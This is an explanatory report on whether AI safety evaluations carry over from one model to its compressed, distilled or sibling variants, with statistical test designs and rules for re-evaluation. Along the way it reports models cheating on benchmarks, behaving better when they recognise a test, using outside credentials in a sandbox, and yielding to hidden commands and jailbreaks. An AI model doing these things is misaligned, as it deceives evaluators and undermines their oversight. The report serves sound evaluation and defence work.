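Mild compression has the best record of preserving safety of any change to a model's weights. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Junyuan Hong and colleagues tested five compression methods on three leading open models. Storing each weight in 4 bits kept most of the original model's trustworthiness, including its resistance to toxic output, but using 3 bits could reduce trustworthiness significantly. Pruning, which deletes weights, did serious damage when it removed half of them. Fraser and colleagues cite another team's similar finding that 2-bit models were more vulnerable than their 4-bit and 8-bit versions.

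These results come from old, small models, so they are only a rough guide to a frontier model in 2026. They also assume that nobody designed the model to misbehave after compression. Bakman and colleagues list several papers in which researchers built a model that behaved well at full precision and badly once compressed. A light evaluation is probably enough when a developer compresses its own model to 4 or 8 bits. More aggressive compression, or a model from an unknown source, justifies a fuller test of the compressed version.

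Distillation is riskier because the student model usually learns from a teacher's answers but gets its starting weights from a different base model. It may not inherit the safety of either. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 was less safe than the safety-trained model it started from. Fraser and colleagues cite related work in which fine-tuning on long written reasoning increased safety and privacy risks more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

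A likely reason is that developers choose the teacher's answers to transfer skill. Worked solutions in maths and programming include few examples of refusing to help with a crime, so the student can become more capable of harm while losing some of its safety training. A clean result for the teacher should therefore not exempt the student from refusal tests, and a clean result for the base model should not exempt the student from capability tests.

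### New instructions and new tools

A change in instructions can sharply alter a model's behaviour without any change to its weights. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put two Claude models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

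The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But they suggest that even the effect of an instruction may not carry over from one version of a model to the next. A company that tested the instruction on Fable 5.1 would have concluded that it made almost no difference.

Safety results also may not carry over to a product that lacks the instructions used in testing. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Haiku 5.5 gave harmless responses to 99.71% of harmful requests when it had a nearly final version of the standing instructions for Anthropic's own app. In longer conversations about weapons, without any such instructions, it did worse than its predecessor. The two tests differ in more than the instructions, so they don't isolate the effect. But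 they do show why a business that builds its own product on Haiku can't assume the app's score applies, and Anthropic advises such businesses to add their own safeguards.

The tools a model uses can also expose a weakness. Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models at resisting hidden commands in tests of coding and computer use. On a separate benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining vulnerability appeared when it operated a graphical interface. A pass on coding tasks would therefore be poor grounds for letting the same model operate a desktop.

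### Capabilities across siblings

The best argument for family exemptions is that capability scores tend to rise together as models get larger. Researchers have trained small models to forecast how models with 7 and 13 billion weights would score on eight benchmarks. The forecasts were within 2 points on four benchmarks and off by an average of 6.9 points on the other four, where scores also varied more between neighbouring checkpoints.

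An error of 7 points may not matter if a model is 40 points below a danger threshold, but it matters a lot if the gap is 5 points. The forecasts also covered general knowledge and reasoning, and dangerous skills can vary much more. The table compares Haiku 5.5 with Sonnet 5.5. The first two rows come from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*, and the last from Help Net Security, whose result is for a pre-release version of Haiku.

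| Test | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku's score as a share of Sonnet's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a computer | 72.4% | 83.9% | 86% |
| Complex tasks on a command line | 39.2% | 70.6% | 56% |
| Multi-stage cyber operations | 3.3% | 46.1% | 7% |

Sonnet leads on every test, as anyone would expect, but no single ratio predicts the size of its lead. Long tasks may explain much of this. If a model completes each step with probability s and the task has k steps that must all succeed, its chance of finishing is

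P = s^k

Suppose one model completes 98% of steps and another 93%. The first would complete a five-step task 90% of the time and the second 70%. For a 50-step task, the figures are 36% and 3%. A modest improvement in general reliability can therefore greatly increase a model's ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

Two models in the same family can score almost the same on general work but differ in a dangerous field. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) puts Sonnet 5.5 two points below Opus 5.5 on a test of professional work. Sonnet scored 1,844 on that test, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 gets faster without a price hike* (2026). But Opus completed 67.6% of the multi-stage cyber operations, while Sonnet completed 46.1%.

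Safety results carry over less reliably within a product line than between sibling models. Sonnet 5 scored 10.3% on a command-line test, while Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6%. Sonnet 5.5's hacking ability was comparable to that of Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it cyber safeguards like those of its most capable models, a first for a Sonnet model. Similar pretraining isn't enough for results to carry over either, as the jump in ability from GPT-4o to o3 showed.

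A pass on a capability evaluation carries over well from a strong model to a clearly weaker sibling, if light tests of the particular skill confirm that the sibling is weaker. It doesn't carry over when the two models score close together, or from a weak model to a stronger one.

### Tendencies across siblings

The closest thing to a common measure of how siblings behave is Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, in which AI models run simulated situations and score the transcripts. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of results for the earlier Mythos Preview, gives the scale as 1 to 10, with 1 the best. The scores that Kaplan cited, as IT之家 reports them, are:

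| Model, from smallest to largest | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The models' average scores differ by at most 0.52, about 6% of the nine points between the best and worst possible scores, so the models are quite similar on average. But an average can hide rare, serious failures. If 99% of a model's transcripts scored 2.6 and the other 1% scored 10, its average would be about 2.67, the same as if every transcript had scored 2.67.

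Comparisons over a longer period are less reliable. Mythos Preview scored about 1.4, which looks far better than any score in the table. Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that Opus 5.5, at 2.79, had the best audit scores of any model to date, so the scenarios or the scoring must have changed. Anthropic broadened its alignment tests for Opus 5.5 to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents. Even the autumn models may not have faced identical tests. Help Net Security puts Sonnet 5.5's audit at about 1,850 scenarios, while *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives roughly 2,000 for Opus 5.5.

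Larger models do better in this table, but older releases do not fit this pattern. Size may help, but the details of training can matter more. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 did better than the higher-tier Mythos 5 on a variety of alignment measures. Anthropic then reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour overall. In October 2025, it had found that the smaller Haiku 4.5 compared well with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 on many measures.

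Kaplan cautions that larger models are better at recognising tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the share of transcripts in which a model internally treated an audit scenario as a test and let this influence a real choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic published little or nothing on whether this made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

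An older experiment suggests that models look better behaved when they recognise a test. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* reports that some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly when Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test recognition in Opus 4.6.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect would have to be to change the ranking. Suppose that recognising a test lowers the score of each affected transcript by x points, and that the figure for Mythos 5.2 also applies to Fable 5.2, which has the same weights. Correcting for this would raise Opus 5.5's average by 0.36x and Fable 5.2's by 0.43x. Fable would lose its lead if

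2.67 + 0.43x > 2.79 + 0.36x

which requires x to be more than about 1.7. Even if Haiku 5.5 never recognised a test, the effect would have to exceed 1.2 points per transcript for Fable to score worse than Haiku. A modest effect would leave the order unchanged, although it would make every model look safer than it is.

Results from Anthropic's weakened sandbox suggest a different grouping. Help Net Security reports that Opus 5.5 used outside credentials or files in 3.3% of scenarios and Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%. Both rates are close to Mythos 5.2's 3.1% and far below those of its predecessors, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5. The three models with similar rates all came out from late September onwards. For this tendency, when Anthropic trained a model mattered more than its product line. A developer inferring one model's behaviour from another's would have done better to use a recent model from another product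 line than the direct predecessor.

But that inference would have failed on peralice's cheating benchmark, where Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable seemed to lie and exaggerate about as often as Opus, and was better only at avoiding recognisable traps.

Anthropic now argues that a new model is aligned largely by describing what has changed since the last one. thezvi accepts that frequent releases make this unavoidable, but worries that the company will dismiss each small change and keep using the argument after it has stopped being credible. The evidence supports that worry. Results from another model in the same family can help testers decide where to look, but they are not a good enough substitute for behavioural tests of the new model. Those tests are mostly automated and fairly cheap.

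### Safeguards across siblings

Fine-tuning weakens refusals more often than any other safeguard, and refusal rates also vary between models in the same family in ways that their audit scores would not predict. Haiku 5.5 had a worse misalignment score than Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5, but it refused more requests than either in tests of malicious computer use, at about 82.6%. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5, its best model on the audit at the time, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests less often than the other models in the comparison. Opus 5.5 was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, so some of the difference may reflect a deliberate choice to refuse less.

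Filters outside the model are, in principle, easier to carry over. A classifier that reads only the user's request gives the same result whichever model answers it. Classifiers that read the model's answers carry over less well, because a new model may phrase the same harmful advice differently. Probes carry over least well, because they monitor a model's internal activity, which training changes.

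Developers also adjust the filters for each release. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's in early testing. Anthropic says the new filters are just as robust. That is possible if the change mostly removed false alarms, but the old filters' test results can't establish it.

Fine-tuning a model can change the whole system's safety result even if the filter stays the same. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests and the model refuses 95% of those that get past it. If the two failures are independent, 0.05% of harmful requests succeed. If fine-tuning the model for another purpose then lowers its refusal rate to 20%, 0.8% succeed with the same filter, 16 times as many.

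A developer can reuse a filter's test results for another model in the same family if the filter, its settings and the kind of traffic are the same, but it should retest the model's refusals and the complete system. Old results are even less useful for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter.

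## Tests of the individual system that can replace an exemption

When an earlier model's results are a poor guide to a new model, somebody has to test the new one, though not always with a full evaluation. A tester can start with cheap tests and run expensive ones only if the cheap ones leave doubt.

### A graduated procedure

The procedure has up to six steps:

1. Record the exact configuration that people will use, including the weights and their numerical precision, the standing instructions, tools, reasoning effort and filters.
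2. Run a light evaluation of capabilities, tendencies and refusals.
3. Compare the results with those of a fully evaluated reference model, using a margin chosen beforehand.
4. If the two models score close together on a dangerous skill, work to bring out the most the new model can do.
5. Attack the safeguards of the complete system.
6. Order a full evaluation if the model fails any step.

An unclear result should count as a failure. Otherwise a developer could pass by testing very little.

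The EU Code contains a simpler version of this. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, providers run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, and these need not meet the Code's standards for full testing. Depending on the results, they then deepen the assessment or repeat the whole process. The Code still requires a full assessment before a systemic-risk model first goes on the market, so in Europe the six steps suit later versions and models outside the Code. Step 3 also covers tendencies and safeguards, which the Code's benchmark comparison for similarly safe models does not.

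| Step | Access the tester needs | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record the configuration | The developer's records, or the downloaded files of an open-weight model | Hours |
| Light evaluation | Permission to send thousands of requests, and a version without filters for capability tests | Days; $20,000 in the earlier invented example |
| Comparison | The reference model in the same set-up | Roughly as much again, if nobody has run the same tests on the reference |
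| Elicitation | The unfiltered model, its written reasoning and preferably a way to fine-tune it | Days or weeks; about $1 to $430 in computing per long run |
| Attack on safeguards | The complete system, and a promise not to block the tester's account | Days or weeks |
| Full evaluation | All of the above, and specialists | At least 20 business days for most risks, under the EU Code |

The costs per run come from hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a cost of about $1.19 for a long run of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $429 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a harder task. Neither figure includes staff costs. The times in the table are rough estimates, except for the EU's 20 days.

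If one variant in five needed the $0.5 million full evaluation, the light and full evaluations together would cost an average of $120,000 per variant, excluding elicitation and attacks. That is about a quarter of the cost of fully evaluating every variant.

### How governments test released models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already carries out several of these steps on Chinese open-weight models.

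| Models tested | Report published | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with four US models for comparison | Less capable than the best US models and much easier to misuse |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025, 36 days after release | Eight capability benchmarks and a censorship test in four languages | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
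| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Nine capability benchmarks, two of them not public | About eight months behind the leading US models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026, 31 days after release | Nine capability benchmarks, and tests of hijacking and safeguards | About as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, seven days after release | 41 exploit tasks and ten attacks on a simulated network | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but well behind the leading US models |

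CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) carefully records the configuration tested. CAISI ran the model on its own servers with weights stored in 8 bits, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. It followed Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of the company's published scores to check for errors. Maths scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. CAISI warned that Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially for safeguards, so a business that uses it would need to test the service separately.

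The record should also state the language of the conversation. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but with 7% when they were in English.

An evaluation's result can depend on who chooses the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as US models released two months before it. CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results and found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to make its model look strong, while a developer seeking an exemption has a reason to make its model look weak. Committing to the tests in advance guards against choosing them for either purpose.

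A tester should also rerun the reference model instead of relying on an old score. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported 24% for the same model on the same benchmark. Whatever its cause, a difference of that size could decide a close comparison.

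None of these evaluations determined whether a model qualified for an exemption, and most came after people had downloaded the weights. Kimi K3 is a partial exception. Its developer, Moonshot, offered the model online on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes reported on 23 July, but they ran only a small set of tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Still, a gap between offering a model online and publishing its weights is a good time for outside tests, and a regulator could reasonably require such a gap. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, by two weeks for extra safety testing.

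Large customers can ask for tests as well. NIST says that CAISI has agreed to support evaluation when US federal agencies buy AI.

### What a clean run can establish

Imagine that a variant handles n independent requests without a single harmful response. The formula given earlier for a company's clean record also gives the 95% upper limit on the variant's failure rate, p. For large n it simplifies to:

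p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. With 3,000 trials, the limit falls to 0.1%. If the model fails once, the tester needs 473 trials to claim a 1% limit.

Many published tests are much smaller. CAISI's test of malicious hacking requests has 30 items, so even a model that refused all of them might comply with up to 9.5% of similar requests. Kimi K3 gained the ability to run its own code on the target in none of the 41 exploit tasks, so its true success rate could be as high as about 7%. This result distinguishes it from the strongest models, which succeeded in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, but doesn't show that Kimi K3 can't do it.

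A rule that allows no failures in 300 trials also sends some good models on to a full evaluation. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has only a 74% chance of passing. But the tester can stop at the first failure, which saves money on bad models. A model that fails 5% of the time would usually fail the test after about 20 requests.

### Whether the variant is worse than its reference

Most exemptions depend on comparing a variant with another model, and a non-inferiority test suits this purpose. It assumes that the variant is unacceptably worse, and the variant passes only if the data rule this out. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because it assumes that the two models are equal and tests for evidence against that. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives the formal version of the non-inferiority test for comparing a new model with an existing one.

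The tester first chooses a margin Δ, the largest increase in harmful responses that would be acceptable. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) stresses that this choice must come before anyone sees the data. The variant passes if the upper confidence limit for its extra failures is below Δ. The number of trials needed for each model is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

where p is the failure rate that both models are expected to have. The value z₁ is 1.645 if the tester accepts a 5% chance of passing a variant that is worse by the full margin. The value z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning that an equally safe variant passes 80% of the time. With a 2% rate of harmful responses and a one-point margin,

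n = 2.487² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 2,425

Halving the margin quadruples the number to about 9,700. With the original margin, cutting the accepted error to 2.5%, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* does, raises the number to about 3,080.

Suppose that in a test of this size the reference model gives 48 harmful responses and the variant gives 55. The variant's rate is 0.29 percentage points higher and the upper limit for the difference is 0.97 points, so the variant just passes. If the variant gave 60 harmful responses, the upper limit would be 1.19 points and it would fail, although the difference between the models would not be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

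Choosing the margin takes more thought than the arithmetic. On a base rate of 2%, a margin of one percentage point allows 50% more harmful responses. That might be acceptable for rude jokes, but not for instructions on making nerve agents.

Testing for many harms separately also makes a safe variant more likely to fail at least one comparison. If a variant is exactly as safe as its reference and has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent comparisons, it will pass all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to about 90% would take roughly 6,200 trials per model in each comparison. A developer with a limited budget should therefore concentrate on the few harms that matter most.

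*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested whether compressed models had lost coding ability, using 542 tasks and a three-point margin. One 4-bit format passed easily on a model with 3 billion weights but narrowly missed the 5% standard on models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion. A developer therefore couldn't use the 3-billion result to exempt the other two models, although the near misses don't prove that compression damaged them.

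Other cost-saving changes can have opposite effects on different models. Some large models use only a few of their components, called experts, for each word, and a company can save money by using even fewer. *SafeStart* (2026) fixed its main comparisons after testing two models, then tested five more. Under particular jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals), unsafe answers increased significantly in two of the five and decreased in two others.

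### Why "no significant difference" proves little

*PresenceBench* (2026) reports a test in which models gave 6 unsafe responses in 72 cases when they followed an added policy for adapting to the user, and 1 in 72 without it. The difference was not statistically significant. But the 95% interval ran from 0.6 percentage points fewer unsafe responses with the policy to 15.7 points more, so the data were compatible with a serious loss of safety. *PresenceBench* rightly presents the result as a reason for further study. A developer that wanted an exemption could have reported the same figures as "no significant difference".

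Popular safety benchmarks can also have too few prompts to reliably detect small differences between models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) estimates how often eight of them would detect the difference between a model that gives harmful responses to 1% of requests and one that does so for 0.5%. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, would detect it 18.7% of the time, and SafetyBench, with 2,100, would detect it 59.3% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,679 prompts per model.

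A small test is enough to detect a large difference between models. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Twenty requests per model would almost certainly have revealed that difference. The light evaluation can therefore catch bad variants with few requests, but clearing a good one takes far more data.

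### Repeated prompts and unreliable judges

These calculations assume that every trial is independent, but testers often reword one request several times or ask for several answers to it. If each prompt produces m answers whose results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Thirty prompts with ten answers each make 300 trials. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, these trials carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and a run with no failures puts an upper bound of roughly 5.5% on the failure rate instead of 1%.

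*Stateful CARS* (2026) reports a test of six versions of an AI agent system on the same 15 tasks. The researchers treated the results as 15 groups, not 90 separate results, and found no average difference in performance. But the interval was too wide to confirm that the new method stayed within their ten-point margin. Two runs of the same configuration showed differences of 13.3 points in opposite directions.

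Using the same prompts for both models reduces the number of trials needed. If each model fails on 2% of prompts, and half of each model's failures are on prompts where the other also fails, the earlier comparison needs about 1,240 prompts instead of 2,425 trials per model.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B each question 20 times. A single answer matched the majority verdict for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three answers did so for 95%. So a few answers can show how the model usually behaves, but an attacker needs only one success. If a model complies with a harmful request 5% of the time, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting a harmful answer. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates started near zero with very few samples per prompt and stabilized only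 after a moderate number. For the most dangerous requests, testers should therefore repeat each prompt many times and report how often at least one answer was harmful.

Automated judges add their own errors. The judge that Fraser and colleagues used on their fine-tuned models had scored 81% on a standard measure of agreement with human annotators. If a judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, true rates of harmful answers of 2% for the reference and 3% for the variant will be measured as about 2.6% and 3.4%. This shrinks the gap from 1 percentage point to 0.79 and raises the chance of wrongly passing the variant in the 2,425-trial test from 5% to about 11%.

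Human checks can reduce this problem. The raters for *PresenceBench* disagreed on only one of 360 safety cases. People can't read every answer, but they could review all those the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest, and the tester could then correct the totals. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also checked whether their models' answers were coherent, which showed when a model had stopped making sense rather than become dangerous.

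### When the scores are close

A light evaluation usually gives each model one standard set-up. If a variant scores near its reference or near a danger threshold, the tester should measure how much better it does with more suitable prompts, better tools, more time or some fine-tuning, and make the same effort for the reference.

The time limit alone can change a test's result. UK AISI tested whether three OpenAI models could take over a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours, so if the testers had stopped each run after a day, they would have recorded at least half of its successes as failures. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. A mistake in the network's set-up made the task easier than UK AISI intended. The agency also switched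 off the models' safeguards, so the results measure capability rather than the risk from the public versions.

Long tests are also hard to repeat often enough for reliable statistics. On a simpler 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Yet Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten about 35% of the time, so the testers could easily have concluded that Kimi K3 could not finish.

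The compute for 300 runs of that attack would cost about $25,500 at the price UK AISI gives for Claude Opus 4.6. A non-inferiority test with 2,425 runs for each of two models would cost about $412,000, nearly as much as the assumed full evaluation. For tasks like these, a developer should expect to rely on expert analysis of a few runs rather than a formal comparison.

Two models can also be close on one test and far apart on another. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks, but on the 32-step attack it matched only a model almost seven months older. AISI said its set-up probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it had not tried to optimise their performance.

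Memorised answers can distort the comparison in either direction. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Irregular hid flaws in open-source code. GLM-5.3's memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. If the variant has memorised the code, it will look more capable than it is, which at worst leads to an unnecessary evaluation. If the reference has memorised it and the variant hasn't, the variant may look weaker, and therefore safe, when it is just as good at finding new flaws. Private tests reduce this risk, which is a strong reason to use some in every comparison.

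### Attacking the safeguards

The tester needs to attack the complete system that users will have, using more than one method. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 30 malicious questions, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them both times. But when CAISI gave it ten exploit-development tasks with no openly malicious purpose, it never refused. A developer that had tested only the questions would have got a good but misleading result.

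To test models' resistance to hijacking, CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 public attacks, used one set of examples to choose the best attack for each situation, and measured that attack's success on another set. Using separate sets prevents an attack that succeeds by chance from making a model look worse than it is. None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to tailor attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models.

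Public attacks are therefore suitable for the light evaluation, while the later step should include attacks made for the particular system. The later step should also include repeated attempts at tasks the system refuses, since UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals of some hacking tasks by trying again a few times.

For open-weight models, these results show only how easy misuse is through prompts, so they don't replace tests of a copy fine-tuned to comply.

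### Adaptive and cheaper tests

Recent research offers ways to reduce the number of questions. Many methods use item response theory, which came from exams for people. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. In the simplest version, which CAISI uses to combine its benchmarks, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A question is most informative when the model has about an even chance of answering it correctly, so an adaptive test gives harder questions after right answers and easier ones after wrong answers. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) estimated models' ability on a common-sense benchmark with 41 of its 5,600 questions. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) reports that an adaptive test that stopped once the result was clear used 32% fewer questions and cost 39% less than one of fixed length.

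Short tests save the most when the answer is obvious. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes an experiment with 395 models in which identifying the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation. Identifying the top three among only the twenty strongest models took 31%. This supports a graduated procedure, in which a short test can clear a much weaker variant and leave more money for testing the close cases.

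Adaptive tests are less suitable for safety. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that they usually need a bank of questions whose difficulty researchers have already measured, and new or safety-critical tests may not have one. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) adds that models answer different questions, which makes them harder to compare directly. The difficulty ratings also come from other models, so the method assumes that the new model finds the same questions hard. If fine-tuning has damaged the new model's refusals on one unusual subject, the test may never cover that subject. Adaptive testing works well for measuring general ability in step 2, but a tester should test the variant on every dangerous subject, regardless of its earlier answers.

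Stopping early needs care as well. A tester who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they look good will pass too many bad models. Some methods remain valid whenever the tester stops, but they can be expensive for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a bound whose width after n trials is

√[ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / 2n]

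Here δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 5%, a tester would need about 32,300 clean answers to bring the upper limit down to 1%, compared with 300 in a test of fixed length. Bounds designed for rare events should need fewer, but a fixed-length test that stops early only at the first failure is simpler and probably good enough for most light evaluations.

### Rare harms and weak attacks

A 1% upper limit on the failure rate provides little reassurance if a single failure could be catastrophic. If people made 10,000 serious attempts a year to get help with a weapon, a system with a 1% failure rate would help them 100 times. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and few testers could write that many realistic and distinct requests.

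Running more trials doesn't make up for poor elicitation. Three thousand unskilled attempts can show that such attacks rarely work, but a skilled attacker may still get through. Measured failure rates may also be too low if the model recognises that it is being tested.

The procedure therefore works best for variants that are clearly weaker than a well-tested reference, or whose likely failures are frequent enough to measure and minor enough to correct after release. If an open-weight model might give substantial new help with weapons of mass destruction, its developer should skip the cheaper steps and complete a full evaluation before publishing the weights.

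## When an exemption expires

A re-evaluation trigger is a change, date or event after which an earlier evaluation or exemption no longer suffices. Existing rules use four kinds: a change the developer makes to the model, the end of a set period, an event elsewhere that casts doubt on the earlier result, and the loss of an exemption that a product had because it was on sale before a law applied.

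### Changes to the model

Measure 7.6 of the EU Code requires a provider to update its risk report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Examples in the European Commission's text include further training after release, access to more tools, and more inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it answers). New tools and extra inference compute don't change the model's weights, so a rule triggered only by changes to the weights would not cover them. A material change in how people use the model, or in the products they build on it, is also grounds for an update.

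The provider must base the updated report on the Code's full risk assessment, though it may keep any parts of the old assessment that are "still appropriate". If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the assessment before offering the changed version in the EU.

The provider must also list in its report the foreseeable conditions under which its case would fail, and update the report if one occurs. Every exemption should include such a list. Suppose a developer exempts a small model from hacking tests because the model can work for only ten minutes at a time. If the developer records that reason, an engineer who later raises the limit to ten hours will know that the exemption has ended.

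Before selling a high-risk AI system, such as a hiring tool, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the AI Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same company continues to use it. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

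CERRE shows how hard the definition is to apply with the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's staff then use it to judge existing employees for promotion, feed it attendance records and add analysis of video recordings. That is probably a substantial modification, because the purpose, data and functions have all changed. Other cases are much less clear:

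- The retailer uses the unchanged tool for all its vacancies, not just entry-level ones.
- It retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts the results for some demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

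In the last three cases, comparing the tool's decisions before and after the change would take little work, and a regulator would probably learn more from it than from an argument about the word "substantial". The first case needs a test on applicants for the new jobs, since the tool itself hasn't changed.

The definition of substantial modification also relies on an initial conformity assessment. A general-purpose chatbot usually has none, so, as CERRE points out, there is nothing to measure its changes against. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

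### Changes planned in advance

Under Article 43, a change to a system that continues to learn after sale is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and documented it at the first assessment. The Act's general definition seems to go further, because it excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned. A provider might argue that this exclusion covers replacing the underlying model, as long as it announced the replacement beforehand.

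Providers therefore have a reason to describe their plans broadly. But "we may move to a newer model" should not be enough, because nobody could have assessed a model that did not yet exist. A useful plan also includes the criteria the new version must meet before it replaces the old one.

The US Food and Drug Administration has the most developed version of this idea, the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled medical software in December 2024. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan has three parts:

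1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, including the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results that the new version must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

If the agency authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. For example, the plan for software that finds wrist fractures in X-rays might allow retraining on images from new hospitals if the software still finds at least 92% of the fractures in a fixed set of test images. The manufacturer could then release a retrained version that finds 93% without a new application, but not one that finds 90%. A version for ankles would also need a new application if the plan did not cover ankles.

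This exemption is granted in advance, but it is much safer than the one California's SB 1047 would have let developers claim before training. The agency approves the pass mark beforehand, and the manufacturer still has to test each new version.

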